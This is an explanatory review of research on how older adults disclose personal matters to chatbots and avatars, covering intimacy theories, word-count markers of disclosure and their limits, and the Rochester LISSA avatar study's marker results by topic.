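# Self-disclosure and emotional reliance when older adults talk with chatbots and avatars

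## What self-disclosure, intimacy and emotional reliance mean

Conversational agents are programs that converse in text or speech, such as chatbots, animated avatars, automated phone callers and talking robots. Businesses, care services and researchers offer them as companions to older adults (here, people aged 60 or over unless a study sets another limit), and some older adults tell them private things. Self-disclosure is psychologists' term for telling another party personal facts, feelings or experiences. Most of the concepts for describing it come from research on what people tell one another.

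A 78-year-old woman might tell an avatar that she gave up driving last year, or that her husband has died and the evenings are the worst part. She may trust the avatar, she may be lonely and have nobody else to tell, or she may just be politely answering its question. It is impossible to tell which from her words alone. Whether the talk puts her at risk depends instead on whether she comes to rely on the avatar emotionally, which means needing it for comfort or company so much that its absence distresses her or it displaces other people.

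### Breadth, depth and closeness

Disclosure has breadth (how many subjects a person opens up about) and depth (how private the revelations are). The reference publisher EBSCO gives the example of someone who may happily list their favorite films but hold back how those films made them feel. "I don't drive any more" is a fairly shallow disclosure, while "I feel useless since I gave up the car" is a deep one on the same subject. Neighbors can chat about many subjects for twenty years without revealing anything very private.

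Breadth and depth are the two dimensions of social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They pictured personality as an onion. Two people start with the outer layers, such as jobs and hobbies, and work inward as long as they expect the rewards of continuing to outweigh the drawbacks. Progress is quick at first, then slows, and can reverse as each person closes off subjects they had once opened. McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts*, a set of textbook summaries, adds that lasting intimacy requires continual and mutual vulnerability. Mutual vulnerability depends on reciprocity, the tendency to answer another person's disclosure with one of about the same depth. If one person stops matching the other's disclosures, Altman and Taylor would expect the relationship to stall.

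A well-known exception is the stranger on the train. People tell the stranger very private things because they never expect to meet again and the stranger's opinion has no consequences for them. A chatbot seems to fit this case partly, since its opinion has few consequences but people can expect to talk to it again. It also has no life of its own to reveal, so whatever it offers in return is something a designer scripted or a model made up.

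Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 intimacy process model treats intimacy as a feeling of closeness that comes out of single conversations. A speaker reveals something personal, and the listener reacts, perhaps with a disclosure in return. The speaker then interprets that reaction, and feels closer if it comes across as understanding, accepting and caring, an impression called perceived responsiveness. This encourages the speaker to reveal more, and over many conversations the moments of closeness build into a general sense that the relationship is intimate. Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco explain in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (1998) that Reis and Shaver gave the speaker's interpretation more weight than either the disclosure or the listener's actual response. A well-meant reply therefore does little for closeness if the speaker takes it as cold, and presumably a reply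 from a program that feels nothing can do a good deal if the speaker takes it as kind.

Diary studies suggest that perceived responsiveness explains only part of the link between disclosure and closeness, whereas on a strict reading of the model it should explain all of it. Laurenceau and colleagues had students fill in a short form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more, for one week in a first study (69 students, 1,494 two-person interactions) and for two weeks in a second. Students reported more intimacy when they had disclosed more and when their partner had, and perceived responsiveness accounted for part of this link. Disclosing emotions also predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts, so it may matter whether the 78-year-old mentions the car keys or the feeling of uselessness. Laurenceau, Barrett and Rovine (2005), in *The Interpersonal Process Model of Intimacy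 in Marriage*, then asked 96 married couples to keep diaries for 42 evenings, and again responsiveness explained only part of the effect. However, people open up to those they already feel close to, so in these diaries closeness may have led to disclosure rather than the other way round.

An experiment can get around this by handing people their topics. Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends*, paired up 572 American students, with a mean age just under 19, who did not know each other. Each of the 286 pairs had 36 minutes. Chance decided whether a pair got 36 questions that grow steadily more personal or 36 small-talk topics, and whether the two sat across a table or texted from separate cubicles. Afterward the students rated the conversation, with these average scores:

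| Conversation | Self-disclosure (1–9) | Perceived responsiveness (1–5) | Closeness (1–7) | Wish for more contact (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate, face to face | 6.81 | 4.16 | 3.25 | 4.62 |
| Small talk, face to face | 5.04 | 3.86 | 2.74 | 4.32 |
| Intimate, by text | 5.43 | 3.87 | 2.89 | 4.21 |
| Small talk, by text | 4.28 | 3.61 | 2.48 | 4.19 |

Intimate questions raised disclosure, responsiveness and closeness both by text and in person. The researchers had predicted a weaker effect by text but did not find one, although the result for disclosure was borderline. Face-to-face pairs scored higher than texting pairs on every measure, possibly in part because people exchange far fewer words in 36 minutes of typing than in 36 minutes of talking.

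The last column, which shows how much the students wanted to see each other again, is the most relevant to reliance. Intimate questions made no statistically clear difference to this, and among those who texted the two averages are nearly identical. Even the group that felt closest averaged 3.25 out of 7. Leckfor and colleagues suggest that students who met through a study may not have expected to meet again. Still, these strangers told each other personal things and felt closer for it without wanting much more of each other's company, let alone needing it.

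Much of the disclosure also depended on the choice of questions. Pairs who texted about intimate topics disclosed somewhat more than pairs who made small talk in person. When an avatar asks older adults about bereavement and they talk about it, their disclosure is partly due to the question.

In an unplanned analysis, Leckfor and colleagues also examined how texting lowered closeness. Texting was associated with less disclosure, which was associated with less closeness both directly (a standardized effect of 0.17) and through lower perceived responsiveness (0.10). Here too, some of the closeness seems to come from the act of disclosing. If this also holds for chatbots, people might feel somewhat closer even to one that responds poorly.

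Sharing feelings with a partner also has well-documented emotional drawbacks for both people, according to *Ease of Mind or Ties That Bind* (Rauers and Riediger, 2022). The paper adds that the gains in closeness found in earlier studies were temporary.

### Use, disclosure, attachment and reliance

Talking to a chatbot or avatar every day, confiding in it, being attached to it and depending on it are four different things. Any one of them can be true of an older adult without the others, though it is easy to infer one from another.

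Frequent use is easier to establish than self-disclosure, intimacy or emotional reliance because software logs it, but it can occur without any of them. A man may speak to a smart speaker thirty times a day to ask for the weather, football scores and reminders about his pills. He has told it nothing private, and he might be only mildly annoyed if his daughter replaced it with a radio and a pill box.

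Disclosure concerns what a person says. It doesn't require earlier contact with the listener, so a single laboratory session can produce plenty of it. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they revealed, having readers judge transcripts, or counting certain kinds of words.

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a particular partner whom no substitute can fully replace. A woman can be deeply attached to a sister she phones twice a year and manage well between calls. Similarly, someone might name a robot, grow fond of it and be sorry when it breaks, without confiding in it or struggling to cope when it is gone.

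Emotional reliance, which several questionnaires call emotional dependence, means needing the agent emotionally. Because everyone relies on somebody to some degree, the term applies only when the agent's absence causes distress or the agent takes the place of other people. Reliance does not require attachment to a particular agent. A widower who cannot bear a silent house may need a voice in the evening but accept any voice, and he may talk to it about nothing more personal than cricket. Reliance does not require heavy use either, since a person might open a chatbot only on the worst nights and still be unable to get through them without it.

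Self-disclosure, intimacy and emotional reliance may well reinforce each other. The intimacy process model suggests that a person who discloses and feels understood will feel closer, disclose more and in time become attached. Reliance presumably also requires something else, such as having few other people to turn to. But people who already rely on an agent could also tell it more because it is the listener they have, and loneliness could lead to both disclosure and reliance. A study that finds the two together therefore does not show that one caused the other, and a study that measures only disclosure has no finding about reliance.

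### What older people tell other people

To judge whether avatars draw unusual disclosures from older adults, it helps to know what older adults tell other people. In the 1980s, a group of researchers including Nikolas Coupland, Justine Coupland and Howard Giles studied talk between generations and described "painful self-disclosure", meaning talk about negative and intimate subjects such as illness, loneliness and loss. *Elderly self-disclosure* (Giles, Coupland and colleagues, 1988) treated it as a matter of relations between age groups as well as between two individuals. According to *Communicative Responses to the Painful Self-Disclosures of Familial and Non-Familial Older Adults* (Fowler and Soliz, 2013), this early research found such talk to be more typical of older adults than of younger ones, and quite common when an older and a younger stranger meet. Telling strangers such things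 breaks the usual rule against giving a new acquaintance bad news about oneself, and it does not fit Altman and Taylor's onion model, in which people disclose intimate things gradually.

Fowler and Soliz collect several reasons from earlier work why older people talk about illness and bereavement. These are big events in their lives, so they count as news. Mentioning a bad hip or a recent loss lowers the listener's expectations and prevents unkind judgments. Talking about pain can also bring relief. The list doesn't include a need for companionship, although that could be behind any of these reasons.

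The listener often has a harder time. A young stranger who hears about a death may prolong an awkward moment by asking more, or seem callous by changing the subject. Coupland and colleagues catalogued the possible replies: a minimal "Oh dear", an attempt to close the topic, questions, sympathy, a painful story of one's own, or pointing out a bright side. Fowler and Soliz surveyed 365 college students, averaging about 19 years old, who rated themselves as more inclined to engage than to withdraw. Engaged replies scored about 3.4 on average, both with grandparents and with older people outside the family, but passive withdrawal, the "Oh dear" kind of reply, still averaged 2.93 with grandparents and 3.20 with the others. The students were rating their own behavior, and probably rated it too favorably.

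Given this baseline, an older woman who tells an avatar about her husband's death in the first ten minutes may be doing what she would do with any new listener, in which case her disclosure is not a sign of a bond with the avatar. But an agent that always responds with interest can also encourage such talk, because a human listener who looks uncomfortable or changes the subject would discourage it. To separate these two explanations, a study needs a human listener who asks the same questions.

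A second line of research concerns whom older people choose to be with. Socioemotional selectivity theory, developed by the psychologist Laura Carstensen and colleagues, explains this choice by how much time people expect to have left. According to *Taking time seriously* (1999), people prioritize learning when they expect a long future and emotional goals when they expect a short one. Age matters because older people usually have less time left. Jiang and Carstensen (2023) tested the theory during the pandemic in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*. At the peak of the pandemic in 2020, people of all ages preferred emotionally meaningful partners. In 2021, after vaccines had arrived, the usual difference between young and old returned.

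Unfamiliar people make up a smaller share of older adults' social networks, as Liao and Carstensen note in *Age-Related Social Selection and Its Associated Emotional and Cognitive Costs Across Adulthood* (2020). Older adults have fewer peripheral contacts than younger adults but just as many close ones, according to *Morale in Old Age*. Loneliness is not the normal state of old age. Older people who live independently are about as lonely as middle-aged people, according to *A Narrative Review of Loneliness and Brain Health in Older Adults*.

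Older people's preference for a few close companions is compatible with the finding that they tell strangers about painful events such as a funeral, because the preference concerns whose company they seek, not what they say once they are with someone. In *The Closer the Better*, Stephenson, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted 180 people aged 18 to 93 five times a day for a week to report whether they had talked to someone about their emotions. Age made no significant difference to how likely people were to have done so, but older participants felt significantly better than younger ones after sharing feelings with a family member. Across all ages, telling a spouse, relative or friend helped more than telling an acquaintance, coworker or stranger, although both helped.

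The theory could imply that older people will either lose interest in a chatbot or grow close to it. They tend to drop new acquaintances, and a chatbot is one, so most of them might try it politely and then stop. But people still want emotional closeness after those who provided it have died or moved. People who see little time ahead even expect more intimacy from their relationships than others do, according to *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness*. For someone in that position, an agent that seems to understand could take the place of a close tie, and survey averages for older adults would be a poor guide to how that person responds.

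## Counting pronouns, emotion words and personal-concern words

Reading transcripts to judge how much each speaker reveals takes a long time, so many researchers count words instead. A common tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues began developing in the early 1990s, as Tausczik and Pennebaker recount in *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (2010). Some of its vocabulary scores rise when people disclose more, but the evidence for this comes mostly from students and internet users rather than older adults. The scores are also poor at picking out the most private things people say.

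### How LIWC scores a reply

LIWC has a dictionary that assigns each word to one or more categories. "Husband", for example, is both a family word and a social word. The program looks up each word in a text and adds one to the tally of every category that contains it. It then divides each tally by the total number of words, so most of its scores are percentages.

Suppose an avatar asks a 78-year-old woman how her year has been, and she replies: "My husband died in March. I miss him most in the evenings, when I sit in the kitchen all alone." LIWC would score these twenty words roughly as follows, though the word lists differ between versions of the dictionary:

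| Category | Matching words | Share of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular pronouns | my, I, I | 15% |
| Emotion words | miss, alone | 10% |
| Social words | husband, him | 10% |
| Personal-concern words (work, leisure, home, money, religion, death) | died, kitchen | 10% |

Some researchers combine several categories into one disclosure score. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) combined self-related pronouns, emotion words and social words, a composite they credited to the psychologist Diana Callaghan and colleagues. Adding the widow's scores in these categories gives 15 + 10 + 10 = 35. The German students in that research, aged 18 to 35, averaged between 33 and 35 when they answered personal questions, so her reply would look about as revealing as theirs.

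It is easy to write replies that the composite scores misleadingly. An older man might tell an avatar, "Can't get up the stairs since April. The only bath's up there." He has disclosed that he has gone months without a bath, which many people would not tell a neighbor. His reply scores zero because it contains no self-related pronouns, emotion words or social words. "I love my family and I love my friends" reveals almost nothing but scores 89, because every word except "and" counts.

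Both of these replies are short, so a single word can change the percentages a lot. In a five-word reply, each word accounts for 20 percentage points. Researchers can get steadier scores by pooling everything a person says in a session, but then a single sentence about wanting to die will hardly change the score of a half-hour chat about gardening.

LIWC also reports four summary scores from 0 to 100, including Authenticity. Researchers often treat a high Authenticity score as a sign of disclosure, although the measure grew out of research on lying. Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues found in *Lying Words* that liars referred to themselves less than truth-tellers and used more negative emotion words. Their program classified 67% of liars and truth-tellers correctly when the topic was constant and 61% overall. If negative emotion words lower the Authenticity score, a grieving person could score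 lower by describing their grief.

### Where the markers come from

Researchers count first-person pronouns as a sign of self-disclosure because it is hard to talk about yourself for long without saying "I" or "my". They were already doing this in 2001, according to *Self-disclosure topic model for classifying and analyzing Twitter conversations* (Bak, Lin and Oh, 2014).

Houghton and Joinson (2012), in *Linguistic markers of secrets and sensitive self-disclosure in Twitter*, looked for more markers. They first compared tweets with messages from Secret Tweet, a site for sensitive posts, and found 16 LIWC markers of secrets. They then had six people rate how sensitive a set of tweets was, and found 10 markers of sensitive disclosure. They wanted software that could flag sensitive text. Notes on an early talk about the project, *Predicting Tweet Sensitivity through Content Analysis* (2010),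 mention alerting users who might be oversharing. The ratings are better evidence here because people who post on a secrets site intend to confess, whereas someone chatting with an avatar may let something slip.

Bak and colleagues tested how well such markers work. Three judges read 301 Twitter conversations and rated each tweet as having no disclosure, medium disclosure (personal but not sensitive facts, such as age, job or plans) or high disclosure (things people usually keep secret). Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had several programs classify whole conversations. One used LIWC categories from Houghton and Joinson's work, including personal pronouns, family words and sexual words. It was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for labeling every conversation "medium".

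First-person pronouns alone did better, at 63.2%, but neither method was good at detecting high disclosure. LIWC scored 0.18 and pronouns scored 0.10 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. This makes sense because people use "I" when talking about breakfast as well as about a tumor. Bak and colleagues' model reached 0.43, partly by using vocabulary from 26,523 anonymous secrets posted online. Its word list includes "acne", "chubby", "bulimia" and "alcoholic". Older people's secrets would presumably require other words, such as those about incontinence or falls.

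In *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ravichander and Black (2018) considered both emotion words and words for family and friends. They argued that people who disclose tend to use strongly emotional words, and that stories from private life usually involve other people. They analyzed 319 conversations between Amazon Alexa users and a chatbot that talked about films and television, and counted only volunteered information as disclosure. If a user was asked about a film and answered that they had seen it, the answer didn't count, but adding that it was their favorite did. By this rule, 13.8% of 5,216 user utterances contained a disclosure.

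A classifier that used only pronouns and LIWC categories found 6% of these disclosures. Its overall accuracy was 86.6%, only slightly above the 86.2% that a program would score by never flagging anything. Adding other features of the utterance, such as its length and exact words, raised the share found to 46.5%, and adding information about the conversation, including the chatbot's previous turn, raised it to 60.5%. Even then, 85% of the utterances that the classifier wrongly flagged contained personal pronouns, and many were direct answers, or questions to the chatbot. It also missed remarks such as "Really wanna grab a smoke", where the speaker had dropped the "I".

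Word counts worked better for comparing groups. Users whose chatbot talked about itself from the start used more first-person pronouns on average than users whose chatbot did so only later (0.84 against 0.57). A marker can therefore help compare hundreds of people even when it is nearly useless for deciding whether one person has confided something.

Ravichander and Black's rule also matters for avatars that interview older people. If an avatar asks a widow how her husband died and she answers, her answer doesn't count as disclosure under their rule unless she goes beyond the question. Bak and colleagues would grade the same answer as medium or high disclosure. Two studies can therefore report very different amounts of disclosure from people who behaved identically.

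Personal-concern words have a weaker basis. In *The Impact of Linguistic Signals on Cognitive Change in Support Seekers*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) built an intimacy score from the Chinese LIWC's words for family, friends, home, sexuality, swearing, work, leisure, money, body and health, reasoning that people who bring up such private matters are being more intimate. They applied the score to 12,868 comments offering support to people with mental health problems on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, a very different setting from an older person talking to an avatar. The categories also capture the subject of a remark much better than its depth, since "The bank closes at four" contains a money word but reveals nothing personal.

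Scores from laboratory sessions also need to be read with caution. In *Revealing All*, Callaghan, Graff and Davies (2013) report on online interviews with 42 people, held in a laboratory and elsewhere. Participants disclosed on a wider range of subjects in the laboratory. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that having a researcher present motivates people to disclose more than they would in a setting they chose themselves.

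### Comparing word counts with human judgment

A more direct test compares passages that readers consider self-disclosing with what the same person said shortly before and after. *Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026) applied this test to 33 people who talked to "Joanna", a spoken daily planner, in up to four sessions over two days. The speakers were probably mostly students, since they received psychology course credit. Joanna asked about their appointments and how stressful those were. A researcher in another room chose Joanna's stock phrases, and Joanna never disclosed anything in return. Even so, the researchers marked 256 passages as possible disclosures, from 28 of the 33 speakers.

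People who disclosed more often used "I" at a higher rate (a correlation of 0.54), scored higher on Authenticity (0.50) and used fewer positive words (−0.44). They also talked more (0.45), which gave them more chances to disclose, so talkativeness may explain part of these correlations.

Next, 37 raters with a mean age of 22 read a selection of 176 passages, each rater judging 68 of them. They decided whether each passage contained self-disclosure and rated its intimacy from 1 to 5. Ferland and colleagues compared these passages with the speaker's words two turns earlier and two turns later. These are some of the average LIWC scores (the first three columns overlap, because they sort the same passages in different ways):

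| LIWC score | At least 85% of raters saw possible disclosure | High intimacy | Low intimacy | Two turns before | Two turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 10.82 | 11.33 | 9.63 | 7.37 | 6.23 |
| Social words | 5.15 | 6.06 | 3.03 | 3.51 | 3.12 |
| Positive emotion words | 3.07 | 1.99 | 4.01 | 3.34 | 4.36 |
| Negative emotion words | 2.22 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Authenticity (0–100) | 91.29 | 89.20 | 93.63 | 86.10 | 67.21 |

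The word "I" and negative emotion words were more frequent in every group of disclosures than in the surrounding speech. Social words were more frequent only in the intimate and widely recognized disclosures. Authenticity was high nearly everywhere, and slightly lower for intimate passages than for less intimate ones. Ferland and colleagues present these as qualitative patterns. Only 30 passages counted as highly intimate, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

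The table also allows a rough check on the composite. Adding the averages for "I", social words and both kinds of emotion word gives about 22 for high intimacy, 18 for low intimacy and 14 or 15 for the surrounding speech. The totals are in the right order, but emotion words don't help separate high from low intimacy. They make up 4.5% of the words in high-intimacy passages and 5.6% in low-intimacy ones, because the composite counts "happy" and "miserable" alike. It would probably work better with negative emotion words alone. Even the total of 22 is far below the 33 to 35 for Kleinert and colleagues' students, who answered different questions and whose scores may come from different word lists, so a cut-off from one study would be meaningless in the other.

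In the University of Chicago master's thesis *Self-Disclosure in Psychotherapy*, Yu (2023) varied the conversation topics instead of relying on raters. Yu recruited 48 people aged 18 to 35 to have two 45-minute conversations with strangers, one that moved on to personal questions and one that stayed with small talk. Faulty recordings and other losses left 39 people, with a mean age of 24. Yu took the last 15 minutes of each conversation, removed all words that appeared in the questions, and combined 73 LIWC categories into four scores. A statistical model using those scores correctly classified 89.66% of the conversations as deep or shallow.

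The model's 89.66% accuracy is weak evidence of how it would do with new people, because Yu trained it on all 71 transcripts and then tested it on a random 40% of them. That is about 29 transcripts, so the model probably got 26 right. When Yu accounted for each participant's group, none of the four scores reliably distinguished deep from shallow conversations. The model was also predicting which questions people had received, so a participant who avoided answering every personal question would still have counted as a high discloser.

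The thesis casts doubt on another marker, how much people say. Participants averaged 914 words in the deep conversations and 1,076 in the shallow ones, whereas the people who disclosed most to Joanna were more talkative.

### Age, wording and language

An 80-year-old and a 22-year-old who reveal the same amount will probably get different word-count scores. In 2003 Pennebaker and Lori Stone analyzed text samples from more than 3,000 people aged 8 to 85. Older people used "I" and similar words less and "we" more, according to The New Republic's *Facebook Study*. Bluck and Alea (2009) report that they also used more positive and fewer negative emotion words. According to Scientific American, people also use more future-tense and fewer past-tense verbs as they age, contrary to the stereotype that older people dwell on the past.

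Older people's lower use of "I" and negative emotion words would reduce their scores on two of the markers that distinguished disclosures in Ferland and colleagues' study. Their greater use of positive words might raise the composite score again, but positive words are a poor sign of intimate disclosure. The shift to "we" also makes disclosures easier to miss, especially among people who have been married for decades. For example, "We lost our first baby" is a very private disclosure but contains no first-person singular pronoun.

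Some of this could be a difference between generations rather than an effect of aging. However, Pennebaker and Stone also looked at ten famous authors over their careers, and six used the first-person singular less as they got older, while only Shakespeare used it more.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing older speakers with themselves, as Ferland and colleagues did with their speakers. For example, they could compare a woman's words about her husband's death with her words about lunch. If they instead use a cut-off based on students, they might wrongly conclude that older people hold back when talking to avatars.

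A high rate of "I" can also indicate low mood. Li and colleagues cite research in which people seeking support got better as they used the first-person singular less. An older man who often says "I" to a chatbot may be confiding in it, or he may be depressed and talk this way to everyone.

Counting words also misses negation, sarcasm and understatement. It records a negative emotion word in "I'm not lonely" and a positive one in "Oh lovely, another funeral." A person who says "mustn't grumble" could mean anything from contentment to severe pain.

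Speech recognition adds its own errors. Ravichander and Black checked 100 utterances and found mistakes in 13, although nearly half of those were still understandable. Yu used an automated transcription service with a reported accuracy of 85%. Error rates may well be higher for people with weak voices or slurred speech. A missing "I" lowers the pronoun score, and a missing "not" misleads anyone who reads the transcript, though it leaves the LIWC emotion score unchanged.

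Translated dictionaries raise a different problem, because languages vary in how often speakers need pronouns. Speakers of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Spanish often leave out the word for "I" when the context or the verb makes it clear. Their pronoun rates therefore can't be compared directly with those of English speakers, and a low rate among Korean pensioners would not show that they were reserved.

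The topic of conversation has a large effect as well. About 55% of the topic labels that raters gave the disclosures to Joanna were for work or study, which fits students describing their day. Retired people asked about their grandchildren will use family words, and people asked about their finances will use money words, even if they only say that the money is fine. Deleting the questions' own words, as Yu did, helps, but a question about money would still bring up "pension" and "rent". Differences in how often personal-concern words appear across topics may therefore come from the questions.

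### Human coders and language models

People who read transcripts can follow negation, irony and the question being answered, but they still disagree about what counts as disclosure. Bak and colleagues' judges reached a kappa of 0.68, which is fairly typical, and Ravichander and Black report 0.64 for a sample of 816 turns. Ferland and colleagues selected 176 passages as likely disclosures, but for 40 of them, fewer than two-thirds of the raters chose even "possibly". Raters' ages could also matter. A 22-year-old might find talk of a bowel complaint very intimate and a remark about savings ordinary, while the 80-year-old speaker might feel the opposite.

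A language model can do this reading at a fraction of the cost. Researchers give it a definition of disclosure, the agent's question and the person's reply, and ask it to grade the reply. Including the question helps a great deal. When Ravichander and Black removed conversational features from their classifier one at a time, the most useful feature was the combination of the user's words and the chatbot's previous turn, probably because it separates volunteered information from plain answers. A capable model should also be able to infer what the man with the upstairs bath has revealed, which is impossible from a count of his pronouns.

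However, language models do not always do better than word counts. Yu also used BART, a language model from 2019, to estimate how likely each person's speech was to contain emotional or insightful disclosure. The average estimate for emotional disclosure was 0.839 in deep conversations and 0.785 in small talk. Together, the two estimates classified 48.28% of conversations correctly, which is no better than chance. Models in 2026 are far more capable than BART, so its failure is weak evidence of how they would perform.

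To find out, researchers would have to give the same transcripts of older speakers to a model and at least two people, then compare how well the model agrees with the people to how well the people agree with each other. If two human coders reach a kappa of 0.65 and the model reaches about the same with each of them, it is doing as well as a third coder would. The result would hold only for that version of the model and those instructions, since changing either can change the grades. It would also help to ask the older speakers to mark what they considered private, because a model that agrees perfectly with young coders will also repeat their mistakes about what an 80-year-old finds hard to say.

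## The Rochester avatar study: nine older adults and 27 topics

Most markers of self-disclosure come from research on students and internet users, but a team at the University of Rochester in New York State has tried several of them on older people. Razavi, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting With a Dialogue Agent*, counted words in conversations about 27 everyday topics between nine older adults and an on-screen avatar. Their abstract reports "stronger self-disclosure for more intimate topics", and Razavi, Schubert and colleagues (2022) repeat the claim in a longer journal version under the same title. The technology news site VentureBeat also reported it. The papers' table of markers supports the claim if disclosure means talking at greater length and using more emotional words. But by the most common marker, the rate of first-person pronouns,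 people disclosed slightly less on the intimate topics.

### A conversation coach in the form of a widow

The avatar is called LISSA (Live Interactive Social Skills Assistance). Earlier versions coached college students and autistic teenagers. Computer scientists and geriatric mental health specialists then adapted it for older people at risk of isolation. A focus group of ten older adults helped choose its character, a 65-year-old widow who moved in with her daughter in the city a few years earlier.

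*Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (Razavi, Ali and colleagues, 2019) describes how LISSA talks. LISSA follows a plan for each topic and asks three to five questions. The software uses each question as context to rewrite the person's answer as a simple sentence that makes sense by itself. If LISSA asks whether someone has seen the new Star Wars movie and the person says "Yes, I have", the software records "I have seen the new Star Wars movie." It then looks for a prepared comment that fits this sentence. LISSA can skip a question the person has already answered and respond to some questions in return, but the designers wrote its material in advance.

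In one first session, LISSA asked a user about breakfast. The user had eaten a granola bar, a banana and a cheese stick. LISSA replied that it tried to have fruit every morning, then moved on to ice cream and favorite foods. When the user mentioned having driven to the laboratory, LISSA said it must be nice to have that freedom. Driving comes up again in a later session, as one of the topics the team considered most intimate.

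LISSA opens topics with thoughts and experiences from its invented life. The designers included these partly because Ravichander and Black had found that a chatbot's disclosures encourage users to reciprocate. LISSA spoke 24,296 words to the users' 29,054. The 2019 and 2022 analyses don't measure how personal LISSA's lines were on each topic. If the script for growing older was more intimate than the script for the weather, users may have been matching LISSA's intimacy as well as responding to the topic.

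Six research assistants rated transcripts of eight people's first sessions and gave LISSA an average of 3.9 out of 5 both for sounding natural and for understanding what the user said. Transcripts from an earlier version, in which a hidden person chose LISSA's lines, scored about the same. LISSA therefore seemed a passable listener to people reading the transcripts, but in the intimacy process model, intimacy depends on the speaker's own impression of the listener.

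After each conversation, LISSA comments on the user's eye contact, smiling, speaking volume and choice of words. *Aging and Engaging*, a project page from Rochester's ROC HCI laboratory, explains that the software searches the transcript for positive and negative words from a list. Two clinical psychologists who treat older patients helped write the list. If users sound too negative, LISSA advises them to be more positive.

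*Aging and Engaging* (Ali, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) describes an 84-year-old man who received the advice after 18 of his 24 conversations. When the topic was pets, he warned that cats carry a parasite that can get into people's brains. Ali and colleagues also class other users' talk about not being able to see their families as negative content. They cite as a model a woman who said she was disappointed to have no grandchildren, then joked that she was lucky to have a "grand-dog" living nearby.

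This is reasonable coaching for someone who wants to make friends at a senior center, but it makes the transcripts harder to use as evidence about disclosure. A user who told LISSA how lonely their evenings were might be told a few minutes later to speak more positively, which would give them a reason to say less about it next time.

### The trial behind the transcripts

The transcripts come from a small randomized trial of LISSA as a coach. Ali and colleagues enrolled 20 people aged 60 or over through community advertisements and a geriatric psychiatry clinic. All of them reported at least mild difficulties with social skills. One had no email access and could not take part. Of the other 19, chance assigned ten to LISSA and nine to a control group that used web pages and videos about conversation skills. One person in the LISSA group withdrew after the first visit, which left nine people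 in each group. (The 2022 paper gives the group sizes as nine and ten.)

The 19 participants had a mean age of 71. Thirteen were women, and nine lived alone. Their average score on a cognitive screening test was consistent with mild impairment. People who find conversation difficult may be more reserved than other older adults, or more at ease with a machine than with a person, so the nine LISSA users are a poor guide to older people in general.

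Each session lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered three topics. The first session took place in the laboratory and the rest at home, on a computer with a webcam. To measure the effect of the coaching, psychologists rated participants in role-plays before and after the program. LISSA users' score for nonverbal problems, such as poor eye contact, fell from 2.11 to 1.00, while the control group's fell from 2.89 to 2.44. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The coaching had no clear effect on verbal skills, which included negative content.

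The two papers on the conversations give different numbers of sessions. The 2019 version reports 80, while the 2022 version gives 80 in its introduction but 72 in its data section. The discrepancy doesn't seem to affect the results, since both versions report 198 conversations on single topics, 668 user turns and 29,054 user words, and their marker tables are identical. The lower figure is more plausible. At three topics per session, 72 sessions would leave 18 conversations missing and 80 would leave 42, and both papers say that only "a few" were missing because of technical problems.

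### Grading the topics

Gerontologists sorted the topics into easy, medium and hard according to their "emotional intensity or degree of intimacy". Easy topics were the kind that come up with new people at a senior center or in the dining hall of a retirement community. Hard topics were more emotional and called for more self-disclosure. The final grading was as follows:

| Grade | Topics |
|---|---|
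| Easy (10) | Getting to know each other (two parts), activities, the city you live in (two parts), family, weather, cooking, plans for today, chores |
| Medium (13) | Pets, gatherings with family and friends, outdoors, travel, money, education, job, technology, books, arts, sleep, health, exercise |
| Hard (4) | Yourself, driving, growing older, life goals |

Driving was one of the hard topics, and for many older people it raises the question of when to stop. The topic "Yourself" covered a person's hopes, wishes and qualities.

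The grades are experts' judgments of what most older people would find intimate, and the papers don't report any ratings by the nine users. The experts seem to have been unsure about some topics. In the earlier design paper by Razavi and colleagues, which planned 30 topics, pets were graded easy and cooking medium, but in the later papers these grades are swapped. The original plan also had six hard topics, including spirituality and staying active, which are missing from the final 27.

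A topic's grade can also be wrong for a particular person. Family counts as easy, presumably because new acquaintances ask each other about children and grandchildren. For someone whose husband has just died or whose son no longer calls, it could be the hardest topic on the list. The same person might find driving easy to talk about, having given it up years ago without regret. Emotional intensity and intimacy are also not quite the same, since a man can be furious about other drivers without revealing anything private.

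### Seven markers

Razavi and colleagues had no agreed set of markers to use, and they describe the features that indicate self-disclosure as "ill-defined". They chose seven, based on earlier studies, and counted them with LIWC. This part of the analysis focused on conversations about users' lives, beliefs and interests. Apart from words per turn, the figures are percentages of all the words that users said:

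| Marker | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 31.97 | 49.61 | 55.45 |
| First-person pronouns | 9.91 | 9.29 | 9.46 |
| Family and friend words | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Positive emotion words | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.54 |
| Drives (affiliation, achievement, power, reward, risk) | 5.71 | 6.82 | 7.26 |
| Personal-concern words | 5.20 | 7.07 | 4.15 |

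Four markers are clearly higher on hard topics than on easy ones: words per turn, both kinds of emotion word, and drives. Family and friend words hardly change. First-person pronouns are a little less frequent on hard topics, and personal-concern words are least frequent there.

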